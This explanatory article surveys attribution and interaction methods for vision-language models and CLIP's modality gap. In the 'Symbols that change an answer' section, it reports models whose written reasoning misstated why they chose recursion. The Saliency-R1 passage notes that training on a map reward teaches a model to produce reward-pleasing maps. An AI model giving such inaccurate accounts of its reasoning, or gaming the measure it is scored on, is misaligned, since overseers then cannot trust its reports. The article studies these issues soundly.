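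TAM then estimates how much of M overlaps with the maps of earlier words, including those in the prompt. It averages these maps into a context map C and gives more weight to words that are closely related to the target. Other occurrences of the target word itself are left out. The refined map is

max(0, M − sC),  with s chosen so that sC is as close to M as possible.

Suppose the raw scores for "fork" are 4 on the fork, 3 on the plate and 0 on the wall, and the context map has 1, 5 and 0 in the same places. The best scaling factor s for the context map is (4 × 1 + 3 × 5) / (1² + 5²) = 0.73. Subtracting the scaled map leaves 3.27 on the fork and a negative value on the plate, which becomes zero. A final filter removes isolated bright spots by sorting the nine values in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and taking an average that favours the middle ones.

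The plate's patches score highly for "fork" because the same hidden states fit both words. Li and colleagues describe this overlap as interference from earlier words, but in most decoder-based VLMs the visual tokens come before the answer and cannot attend to it, so writing "plate" cannot have changed their hidden states. Subtraction removes what the maps have in common, which may make the map clearer without showing how "plate" affected the model's choice of "fork". That influence passes through the text tokens, which TAM scores separately.

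Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, refine the same approach in two ways. First, they run the model on the image at three sizes and average the resulting maps, because an object may fall across patch boundaries at one size and not at another. Second, they build the context map differently. For each earlier position, they compare the model's 50 most likely next tokens with the 50 most likely at the target position. They weight earlier word j in proportion to 1 − rⱼ, where rⱼ measures how similar the two ranked lists are. As in TAM, they then fit the context map to the target's map, subtract it and keep the positive part.

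TAM gives the most weight to earlier words that are related to the target, while Liang and colleagues give the most weight to those whose predictions differ from the target's. Both versions produced maps that matched object outlines better, and darker maps for function words such as "is". Even subtracting a plain average of the earlier maps helped, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing a background that many words share, whatever its cause.

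The subtraction can remove score from the correct place when an earlier word refers to the same place as the target. In "The man's shirt is yellow", the maps for "shirt" and "yellow" should both highlight the shirt. If the raw map for "yellow" is 4 on the shirt and 0 on the wall, and the context map is 5 on the shirt and 1 on the wall, then s is 20/26 = 0.77, and subtracting 0.77 × 5 from 4 leaves only 0.15 on the shirt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In a sample of words for objects, their subtraction removed 83% of the total score outside the object's outline but also 58% of the score inside it.

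### Answers after a chain of reasoning

Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer can depend on the image indirectly, through words in the reasoning. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces both steps, from the image to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer. To explain a single predicted token, the method multiplies each visual token's value vector by its attention weight in every layer and head, then computes how much the result adds directly to the predicted token's score. This corrects one weakness of attention maps, since a large weight on a value vector near zero now adds almost nothing.

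When a model reasons before it answers, one method multiplies the matrix of the answer's attention to the reasoning tokens by the matrix of those tokens' attention to the image patches. A patch scores highly only if the answer attended to a reasoning token that attended to that patch.

The calculation reuses numbers from normal generation, so it needs no further passes through the model. But it ignores what the model does with the information afterwards, including in the small networks between attention layers. Gong and colleagues accept that their maps may not be the most faithful, because they need to compute them quickly enough to use in training. They reward the model when its map falls inside a box that a person drew around the relevant region. After such training, a map inside the box is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the model has learned to produce such maps.

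### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion needs only the model's output, whereas the methods described so far need its internal values. A researcher covers one part of the image with a grey square, asks the question again and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. Repeating this for every cell of a K × K grid gives a map of these drops. An 8 × 8 grid takes 65 queries, 64 with a covered cell and one with the full image.

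Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many parts at once, in random combinations. In their method, the importance of a pixel is the average output score over all masks that leave that pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also describes it. With N random masks Mₙ and an output score f, the estimate for pixel x is

S(x) = Σₙ f(image ⊙ Mₙ) Mₙ(x) / (N · E[M(x)]),

where E[M(x)] is the average value of the mask at that pixel. Suppose four masks give "yellow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The shirt is visible in the first two masks and a piece of wall in the first and third. The shirt then scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the wall (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. The wall's score is far from zero although the wall made little difference, so only comparisons within a RISE map mean anything.

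Petsiuk and colleagues made masks by drawing small random grids, enlarging them with soft edges and shifting them by a random amount. Switching pixels on and off independently would create speckled images, which can have erratic effects on a model, and there would be too many possible masks to sample. In one photograph of sheep, an image classifier also predicted a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The method also works for captions, with f as the probability of the next word.

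Covering part of an image can mislead the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. A drop in the score may therefore come from the mask's shape rather than the missing content. RISE is also slow, needing 4,000 to 8,000 queries per map according to *AnswerMap* (2026), and each query to a commercial model costs money.

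### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* reduces the number of queries by showing the model narrow strips of the image. The method has four steps.

1. Cut the image into K horizontal bands and, separately, into K vertical bands.
2. Show the model each band on its own, with the user's query and the question "Is the following present in ANY of these tiles?"
3. Read the scores of "yes" and "no" for the first token of the reply and convert them into a probability, p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).
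4. Multiply the probability for each row by the probability for each column: Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column).

This takes 2K queries for a map of K × K cells, or 16 for an 8 × 8 grid. With K = 2, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 for the top row, 0.9 for the bottom row, 0.2 for the left column and 0.8 for the right column. The bottom right cell then scores 0.72, the bottom left 0.18, the top right 0.08 and the top left 0.02.

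Wide bands give a coarse map, but thin ones leave too little for the model to recognize. In tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, the maps agreed best with the model's own pointing when there were six bands in each direction. They were little better than chance at 40 bands, each about 13 pixels wide on the 512-pixel image. The method can also multiply maps from several grids. Grids of 3 and 5 bands take 16 queries in total and divide each side of the image into seven pieces, because their inner boundaries never coincide.

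The method needs only the model's first-token probabilities, so it also runs on proprietary models. One demonstration queried GPT-6-sol, a proprietary model, through its API. The query was "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", and the photograph showed two trucks at about the same height. An 8 × 8 map from 16 calls covered both trucks, while a combination of several grids, with 58 calls, narrowed the map to the correct truck. This is only an example, and the systematic tests used four open-weight models. If a provider returned text without probabilities, each band would yield only a yes or a no, and the map would lose its gradations.

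Multiplying rows by columns creates false cells when the query matches two objects. If one object is at the top left and the other at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get high probabilities, so all four cells light up, including the two that contain nothing relevant. Combining grids does not help, because the result is still one row profile multiplied by one column profile. Objects side by side in the same row are less of a problem. In another photograph, GPT-6-sol's map showed two keyboards with a dark gap between them.

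AnswerMap also differs slightly from the other methods in what it explains, because it shows where the model recognizes what the query is about. The band question contains the user's query but not the model's answer, so the map would be the same whether the model had answered "yellow" or "blue". The answer often comes from the highlighted region. Covering that region changed 53% of correct answers on a set of questions about text in photographs. But the map alone cannot explain why the model chose the wrong colour for a shirt it had located correctly.

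### Necessary or sufficient?

Occlusion hides a region of the image to test whether the model needs it to reach the same answer. Showing the model only that region tests whether the region is sufficient. The results differ whenever an answer involves more than one region.

Suppose a truck has the number 14 painted in two places, and the model gives "14" a probability of 0.95 if at least one copy is visible and 0.05 otherwise. Covering either copy alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so occlusion gives both copies a score of zero.

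Suppose a model is asked whether two people in different corners of a photograph are wearing matching shirts. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if both shirts are visible and 0.5, a guess, otherwise. Covering either shirt lowers the probability by 0.4, so occlusion finds both. Showing one shirt alone, however, gives a probability of 0.5, the same as showing only a piece of wall.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, combine the two measures in a black-box method, EAGLE. It divides the image into irregular regions that follow colour boundaries and scores a set S of regions by

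F(S) = p(answer | only S) + 1 − p(answer | everything except S).

For an answer of several tokens, EAGLE sums this quantity over the tokens of interest, keeping the preceding words fixed. It starts with the region that has the highest F, then repeatedly adds the region that raises F most until it has ranked them all.

The table shows the scores that four methods give in the two imagined cases. For RISE, each patch is visible in half of the masks, and for EAGLE, the set S contains a single patch.

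| Score | One copy of the number | Wall | One of two shirts | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (drop when covered) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Patch shown alone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RISE (average when visible) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| EAGLE, first step | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

RISE and EAGLE find the relevant patches in both cases because they test more than one combination of regions. But neither score distinguishes the two cases, since one copy of the number and one shirt can both score 1.00 in EAGLE. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the two parts of F separately.

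AnswerMap belongs with the second row. If no single band contains both shirts, none of its queries tests the comparison that the answer depends on. The map can still highlight both people if the model recognizes each as relevant, but it cannot show that the answer needs the two together. *AnswerMap* tested questions about relations between objects but did not score them separately, and it lists counts and relations among the next steps for the method.

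EAGLE is slow because it is thorough. Ranking N regions takes (N² + N) / 2 queries, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Chen and colleagues report averages of 176 to 804 seconds per explanation, depending on the model and the task, while two gradient-based methods took 12 to 63 seconds. EAGLE needed at most 18 gigabytes of memory, while the gradient-based methods needed up to 97, because it does not store intermediate results for a backward pass.

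### Access, cost and meaning

The methods differ in what a user needs to run them, and a bright cell means something different in each.

| Method | Access | Cost | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass | Patterns that favour the output are present here |
| Relevance rules | Attention weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass per output | Content from this patch reached the output through attention that favoured it |
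| GLIMPSE | Attention weights and gradients | One backward pass per answer token | The same, combined over the whole answer |
| Token Activation Map | Final hidden states and output vectors | One forward pass | This patch's hidden state fits the word better than the context map predicts |
| Context residualization with three image sizes | Final hidden states and output vectors | Three forward passes | The same, with a different context map |
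| Occlusion | Answer probabilities | K² + 1 queries | The answer becomes less likely without this cell |
| RISE | Answer probabilities | Thousands of queries | The answer is likelier when this pixel is visible |
| EAGLE | Probabilities of given answer tokens | (N² + N) / 2 queries | This region helps to produce the answer or is hard to do without |
| AnswerMap | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 2K queries | The model recognizes the query in both this row and this column |

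For Qwen3-VL-4B on one data-centre GPU, *AnswerMap* reports 0.18 seconds for a map from the relevance rules, 0.41 seconds for its own 8 × 8 map and 1.80 seconds for occlusion. On a model with 30 billion parameters, AnswerMap took 1.25 seconds and the relevance rules took 1.35. These times are short enough that someone with an open-weight model can compute several kinds of map for the same answer. If the relevance rules highlight the shirt but covering it leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have a second source for the answer elsewhere in the photograph or in the wording of the question, or the relevance map may be wrong. Covering the shirt together with other regions, or removing the image, can help distinguish these explanations.

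## Why are answers that depend on image and words together hard to explain?

Suppose a model scores two captions against two photographs, giving 1 when a caption matches a photograph and 0 when it doesn't.

| | "yellow shirt" | "blue shirt" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a yellow shirt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Photograph of a blue shirt | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score averages 0.5 for each photograph and for each caption, so knowing only the photograph or only the caption doesn't help predict it. A matching pair adds 0.5 to the mean, and a mismatched pair subtracts 0.5. This effect is a cross-modal interaction, the part of an output that depends on image and text jointly and can't be divided between them.

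Separate heatmaps for image and text don't show whether a model compares the two. If a model gives a score of 1 when the caption matches the shirt in the photograph and 0 when it doesn't, a heatmap of a yellow shirt captioned "yellow shirt" would highlight the shirt, because changing its colour lowers the score to 0. A heatmap of the caption would highlight "yellow" for the same reason. A cruder model might give one point for any yellow shirt and one point for any caption containing "yellow". Its heatmaps would look the same, because changing the shirt's colour or the word still lowers the score by one point. But this model never compares the caption with the photograph, and it gives a blue shirt captioned "blue shirt" a score of 0.

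### Splitting a score into four parts

For a set of images v and texts t, any score can be written as

f(v, t) = μ + a(v) + b(t) + c(v, t).

Here μ is the mean score over all pairings. The image effect a(v) is image v's average score over all texts, minus μ. The text effect b(t) is text t's average score over all images, minus μ. The interaction c(v, t) is whatever remains. In the shirt table, μ is 0.5, both effects are zero and the interaction is ±0.5. For the cruder model, μ is 1, both effects are ±0.5 and the interaction is zero.

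These parts depend on which inputs are in the set, so any claim about interaction applies to a model and a particular set of inputs. With three photographs of yellow shirts, one of a blue shirt and a matching caption for each, the mean rises to 0.625. A yellow shirt with a yellow caption now gets 0.125 each from the image and the text, and only 0.125 from the interaction, although the model has not changed.

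### Does the model need the interaction?

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) turns this decomposition into a test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). EMAP runs the model on every pairing of N images with N texts, then replaces each prediction with μ + a(v) + b(t), leaving out the interaction. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive scores come closer to the model's own in squared error. If accuracy falls, the model was using interactions to get answers right. The test takes N² predictions, or 250,000 for 500 image-text pairs.

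Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on artificial data in which the label depended entirely on an interaction between the two inputs. Without interactions, two models that had classified at least 99% of the examples correctly did about as well as guessing. Hessel and Lee then applied EMAP to LXMERT on two question sets designed to require both image and text. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so LXMERT could do better than this baseline by adding up separate clues from the image and the question.

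The results were different for seven tasks built from social media posts, such as classifying the intent of an Instagram post or the sentiment of a tweet. In six of them, removing the interactions made almost no difference. On one sentiment task, a model capable of using interactions scored 80.9% with them and 80.7% without them, while a linear model scored 76.1%. Nearly all of the better model's advantage therefore came from how it processed the text and the image separately, rather than from interactions between them.

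Additive scores can also preserve a model's accuracy when the model does use interactions. Suppose it gives 1 only if the shirt is yellow and the caption mentions a shirt. With two photographs and two captions, the additive scores are 0.75 for the pair that meets both conditions and 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 for the others, so a threshold of 0.5 still classifies all four correctly. Hessel and Lee found that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one visual and one textual feature. The exceptions are matching, as in the shirt table, and its opposite. With three features on each side, they sampled over five million random functions and found none that additive scores could reproduce. They therefore warn against concluding from EMAP that a task itself needs no interaction.

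### Drawing the interaction

EMAP gives one number for a dataset, while *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same decomposition to draw heatmaps for a single image and question. DIME divides the score of an answer into a part from the separate inputs and a part from their interaction. It explains each part with LIME, a black-box method that alters pieces of the input at random and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. This produces four explanations, two for the image and two for the text.

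In one example, LXMERT answered "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?" An ordinary LIME heatmap highlighted parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's heatmap for the image alone highlighted the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which favour "glass" whatever the question. Its interaction heatmap highlighted only the table.

To check DIME against a known answer, Lyu and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of ten-number vectors. The label depended on the sum of all the numbers, to which each vector contributes separately, plus the dot product of the two vectors, which depends on their interaction. DIME's explanations correlated at about 0.98 with the true separate contributions and at about 0.95 with the true interaction. LIME's explanations correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 with both, because LIME doesn't separate the two.

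When the question about a real image was replaced with another about the same image, LXMERT's interaction heatmaps changed a great deal, with an average cosine distance of 0.81, while the image-only heatmaps hardly changed. The stability of the image-only heatmaps is weak evidence, because the image-only part is averaged over questions and so can't depend much on any one of them.

DIME needs a numerical score for every candidate answer, and it did not work well on a model that returned only its chosen answer. Its interaction heatmaps show which image patches interact with the text, but not which words each patch interacts with.

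### Scoring pairs of patches and words

For dual encoders such as CLIP, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a score for every pair of patch and word. They compare the photograph v with a black image v₀, and the caption t with a sequence of empty padding tokens t₀:

D = f(v, t) − f(v₀, t) − f(v, t₀) + f(v₀, t₀).

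D is zero for any model that only adds an image effect to a text effect. With the blue shirt and its caption as the references for the yellow ones, D is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the matching model and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the cruder model.

The next step is to divide D among the pairs. The method changes the black image into the photograph in small steps and uses gradients to measure how much each patch moves the image embedding along the way. This gives patch p a contribution vector uₚ. The same procedure gives word s a vector wₛ, and the score of the pair is their dot product:

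A(p, s) = uₚ · wₛ.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and a patch of yellow shirt contributes (0.8, 0.1). If "yellow" contributes (0.9, −0.2), the pair scores 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. If "blue" contributes (−0.5, 0.3), that pair scores −0.40 + 0.03 = −0.37. The scores of all pairs add up to D, apart from small errors due to the finite number of steps. A user can select a word to see its scores as a heatmap over the photograph, or select a region to see its scores over the caption.

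The derivation depends on the two encoders never exchanging information, so the formula does not apply to fusion encoders or decoder-based VLMs. In practice, Moeller and colleagues compute the scores from vectors near the end of each encoder, where each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. They warn against treating the results as guaranteed to be faithful.

Even so, the method found a pattern that separate heatmaps could not have shown. In photographs with two different objects, both named in the caption, the score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. Mismatches therefore often lower CLIP's score for a caption instead of having no effect. The exceptions often involved objects that commonly appear together, such as those on tennis courts or in bathrooms.

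Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate pair scores by hiding parts of the input. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random patches and words, measures the similarity each time, and fits the formula

similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

to the results, where the sums run over the visible pieces and the visible pairs. The pairs include two patches or two words as well as a patch and a word. Since a dual encoder processes images and texts separately, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions need only 2,000 encoder runs but provide a million similarities.

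Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations could link several words to the right objects. They combined four images into one and used captions that named one to four of the objects. A perfect explanation scores 1 and a random one scores 0.25.

| Method | What it scores | One object | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | Single patches and words | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
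| Shapley values | Single patches and words | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | Patch-word pairs | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP (70% of the input visible on average) | Single pieces and all pairs | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The decline in the first two rows is expected, because one heatmap cannot link four words to four places. The test also relies on CLIP connecting each word with the right object, which it doesn't always do. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar". The high similarity was correct, but part of it came from this mistaken match.

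Other researchers have extended this approach. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes a table of patch-word interactions for any model that a user can query with masked inputs, and *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical dual encoder. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and an image of 196 patches with a text of 30 tokens already has 25,425 pairs. Pairs may also not be enough, since asking whether two people's shirts match involves two image regions and the wording together.

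### Two answers from LLaVA

Early tools for decoder-based VLMs did not measure interactions. LVLM-Interpret, which Stan and colleagues released in 2024, has a chat window where a user uploads an image, asks a question and can paint over parts of the image before asking again. The tool stores the model's attention weights while the model answers, then displays raw attention, relevance maps and a causal graph.

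An algorithm builds the graph from the last layer's attention weights. It looks for tokens that remain related after accounting for the other tokens, and arranges them in a tree around the word to explain. The user can widen the explanation by including tokens further from the centre. Stan and colleagues do not report masking the selected tokens to see whether the answer changed.

In their two main cases, both with LLaVA-1.5, the answer about the garbage truck's door followed the wording of the question, but the answer about the man's shirt followed the colour they had painted it. The shirt answer stayed the same when they rephrased the question.

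The truck case varied only the text. Testing whether the photograph had any influence would also require a picture of the same truck with its door in the other position, and trying both wordings with each picture. The results would fill in a table like the one for the shirts.

Two cases also can't show how often LLaVA follows the wording, though they do show that both kinds of behaviour occur. Stan and colleagues chose them to illustrate the tool, from a benchmark of images known to be hard for such models. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to pick, say, 200 questions at random before seeing any answers, and ask each one in two wordings. If the model contradicted itself on 30 of them, the rate would be about 15%, give or take five percentage points.

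### How much do models rely on text?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measured reliance on text over whole datasets with Shapley values, a concept from game theory. To compute a token's Shapley value, one starts with everything hidden and reveals the tokens one at a time in a random order. The value is the average change in the output when that token appears, over all possible orders. In practice, Parcalabescu and Frank estimate it from a random sample of masked inputs. If φⱼ is the Shapley value of token j, the text's share is

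text share = Σ|φⱼ| over text tokens / Σ|φⱼ| over all tokens.

The absolute values mean that a token that lowers the score counts as much as one that raises it.

On a benchmark of captions and slightly altered, incorrect versions of them, CLIP's text share averaged 51% and LXMERT's 42%. Four versions of ALBEF, a model with separate encoders followed by joint layers, had shares of 56% to 62%. The text share does not reveal interactions. Suppose the shirt and the word "yellow" are the only two pieces, and the matching model gives 1 only if it receives both. Whichever piece is added second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. In the cruder model, each has a value of 1, so the text share is 50% for both models.

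Text accounted for a much larger share in decoder-based VLMs. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) tested four models with seven billion parameters each, released in 2023 and 2024. When these models answered questions about photographs, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions, based on samples of 100 questions per dataset. The image accounted for a larger share when the models explained their answers than when they gave them, which suggests that the explanations did not just restate what had produced the answers.

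Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in their survey, *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, that text often influences models' answers more than images do. One cause is training data in which the wording gives away the answer. In one study they cite, models asked to count objects answered "two" 51% of the time. They also point out that some tasks hardly need the image.

More recent models show that reliance on text varies with the questions. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 open models with up to 90 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the information that determines an answer into four kinds:

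- information that image and text both provide
- information that only the image provides
- information that only the text provides
- synergy, which arises only from the combination.

In the shirt example, all the information is synergy. Xiu and colleagues estimated the four amounts by running each model normally, then with the image embeddings replaced by noise, then with the text embeddings replaced.

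The first two kinds were consistently small. Synergy was high on a general test of visual reasoning and on questions about whether an object is in the picture. Synergy was lower, and text-only information higher, on medical questions and on a test of relations between objects. The share of text-only information a model uses on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how it handles another.

### Why a share does not measure correct use

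A model can have a text share of 90% and still rely heavily on the image. For example, a model may be able to answer only if it is given one particular patch and all nine words of the question. All ten pieces are equally necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and the text share is 90%. Yet the answer may come entirely from the patch, with the words only specifying what to look for.

The text share can also stay almost the same while accuracy falls sharply. In the MM-SHAP study, LXMERT had to tell correct captions from ones with the wrong number of objects. It ranked the correct caption higher in 69.2% of cases when the correct numbers were small, but in only 42.6%, which is below chance, when the correct numbers were larger and the wrong ones small. Its text share was 47.3% in the first test and 46.4% in the second. LXMERT used the image about as much in both tests, but its bias toward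 small numbers helped only in the first.

A strong interaction between image and words does not guarantee that the model used the right part of the image. Lyu and colleagues describe a question about the colour of a dog's paws that LXMERT correctly answered as white, although the interaction heatmap highlighted a nearby cat that was also white. They found eight such coincidences among 118 questions.

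### Symbols that change an answer

An image can have a large effect on an answer even when it should have none. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 a simple programming problem that can be solved equally well with recursion, in which a function calls itself, or with a loop. They added a picture of a coloured shape, told the model to look at it, and sampled 20 solutions for each of 288 symbols (24 shapes in 12 colours).

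Claude and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture, but always did when shown a red heart. Gemini used it in 40% of its solutions without a picture and in 90% with a yellow checkmark. Random noise and ordinary photographs caused no comparable shift. The effects of pictures correlated only weakly with those of captions such as "an image of a yellow heart" (−0.05 to 0.31 across the three models), so the words did not stand in for the picture. Shuffling a symbol's pixels or rotating the symbol greatly weakened the effect, so shape mattered as well as colour.

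The models' explanations of their own answers were unreliable. When a symbol shifted Gemini's rate of recursion by at least ten percentage points, 71.5% of its written reasoning described the symbol as irrelevant. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. When a symbol had no effect, 74.7% of its reasoning still described the symbol as having determined the solution.

The figure for Gemini is less certain than it looks because, with 20 samples and a true rate of 40%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 11 points. Some symbols that counted as influential may therefore have had no effect. But chance cannot explain why Claude and GPT-5.4 switched from never using recursion to always using it.

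The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted the pictures without mentioning them, a mostly different set of pictures had strong effects. Across the 288 symbols, the effects with and without the instruction to look at the image had a correlation of at most 0.18 in any model. How a heart affects the code therefore depends on the words that come with it, which is a cross-modal interaction.

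## How can a space shared by images and texts be drawn and compared?

A dual encoder such as CLIP scores a photograph against a caption using only the positions of their embeddings in the shared space. A plot of many embeddings can therefore show how the model organizes a collection of images and texts.

### How contrastive training places images and captions

CLIP learns where to put images and captions through contrastive training. A batch of N photographs and their captions gives N² possible pairings, of which N are correct. Training computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of every photograph i and caption j and tries to minimize the loss

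L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

averaged with the same expression for finding the right photograph for each caption. The fraction is the probability of the right caption, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, determines how much a difference in similarity counts. CLIP ended its training with τ = 0.01, which means that a caption with a similarity 0.05 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability.

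One might expect photographs of dogs to end up among captions about dogs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that CLIP's images and texts occupy two separate regions. They called this separation the modality gap and defined it as the difference between the mean image vector and the mean text vector,

Δ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ,

where every embedding has length 1. For CLIP, the length of Δ was 0.82 on 5,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

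A small example shows how a model can match images and captions perfectly despite a large gap. Suppose two photographs have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and their captions have (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The first coordinate indicates only whether the input is an image or a text, and the other two represent its content. Their cosine similarities are as follows.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
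|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.36 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.36 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Caption 1 | 0.28 | −0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Caption 2 | −0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1 |

The mean vectors are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4), so the gap is 1.2. Yet each photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with its own caption and −0.36 with the wrong one. At CLIP's temperature, this difference makes the loss almost zero. The two unrelated photographs have a similarity of 0.36, which is higher than either has with its own caption. The loss does not penalize this because it includes no comparisons between two images or two captions.

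### Amumo

Humer, Prasad and colleagues (2023) presented Amumo, an interactive tool for exploring spaces shared by images and texts, in *Understanding and Comparing Multi-Modal Models*. Their online article, *Exploring and Analysing the Latent Space of CLIP-like Models*, uses Amumo to compare three dual encoders, starting with 100 random image-text pairs from MSCOCO.

The space can be drawn as a scatter plot, in which a grey line joins each photograph to its caption, or as a similarity heatmap. In the scatter plot for CLIP, the photographs form one cloud and the captions another, with the lines running between them. The heatmap is like the table above, but with 200 rows and columns and with colours instead of numbers. Two of its quadrants compare images with images and texts with texts, and the other two compare images with texts. The first two quadrants are much brighter, which makes the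 gap visible. The heatmap shows the original similarities without any projection, but 5,000 pairs would need 100 million cells.

The three models are trained differently. CLIP uses the loss above. CyCLIP adds two penalties to it. The first applies when two photographs are more or less similar to each other than their captions are. The second applies when photograph i matches caption j better or worse than photograph j matches caption i. CLOOB leaves the correct pair out of the sum in the denominator. Before computing the loss, it replaces each embedding with a weighted average of embeddings from the batch, a step called Hopfield retrieval. CLIP and CyCLIP had a clear gap, although CyCLIP's two clouds were nearly parallel. CLOOB's training largely closed the gap.

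Humer and colleagues then repeated an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They manually closed the gap in CLIP and CyCLIP by moving the images and texts towards each other along Δ, and recomputed the loss on 5,000 MSCOCO pairs.

| Model | Gap before | Loss before | Gap after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.819 | 0.355 | 0.035 | 1.125 |
| CyCLIP | 0.873 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.849 |

After the move, CLIP's loss rose from 0.355 to 1.125, so the typical probability it gave the right match fell from 0.70 to 0.32. For CyCLIP, the probability fell only from 0.47 to 0.43. Humer and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. If the two clouds have the same shape, as in the small example, they still fit together after the move. CLIP's clouds have different shapes, so moving them disturbs the matches. However, CyCLIP learned from far fewer pairs than CLIP, so the comparison does not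 isolate the effect of its two penalties. Across both models, before and after the move, CLIP with its gap intact had the lowest loss.

Humer and colleagues thought that CLOOB's small gap came mainly from the retrieval step. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim (2024), in *Topological Perspectives on Optimal Multimodal Embedding Spaces*, tested this with four models, using CLIP's loss and CLOOB's loss each with and without retrieval. The loss is the more likely cause, because in their plots CLOOB's loss reduced the gap even without retrieval, while CLIP's loss with retrieval left the gap in place.

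Amumo can also reveal patterns in the data. Among pairs whose captions contained "dog", some lines of the heatmap were unusually dark, and most of these corresponded to pictures of hot dogs or pictures without a visible dog. In a collection of generated images, CLIP gave similar embeddings to pictures that had little in common except that a content filter had blurred them.

### Rotating a photograph

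In another test, Humer and colleagues rotated a photograph through 360 degrees in 100 steps and compared all the resulting images with one another in a heatmap. They used four models: CLIP, CyCLIP and two versions of CLOOB. For some photographs, the heatmaps showed a checkerboard of lighter and darker blocks, with changes around multiples of 90 degrees. This happened in the three models with convolutional image encoders but not in the version of CLOOB with a vision transformer.

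This might be a difference between the two kinds of encoder, but no two of the four models differed only in their encoder. CLIP and the transformer version of CLOOB had each learned from 400 million pairs, and the other two models from far fewer. The two CLOOB models therefore also differed in their training data, and CLIP and the transformer version of CLOOB also differed in their loss. CLIP showed the checkerboard, so a large training set alone does not prevent it. Humer and colleagues suggest comparing two versions of CLIP, one with each type of encoder, on more images.

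The transformer's heatmap had more patches of low similarity than those of the convolutional CLOOB, which suggests that rotation changed the transformer's embeddings more. The missing checkerboard therefore does not mean that the transformer handled rotation better.

### How 2-D projections distort distances

The three common methods of 2-D projection distort the original space in different ways. PCA plots the embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most. It is deterministic and keeps the broad layout, but it discards variation in all other directions.

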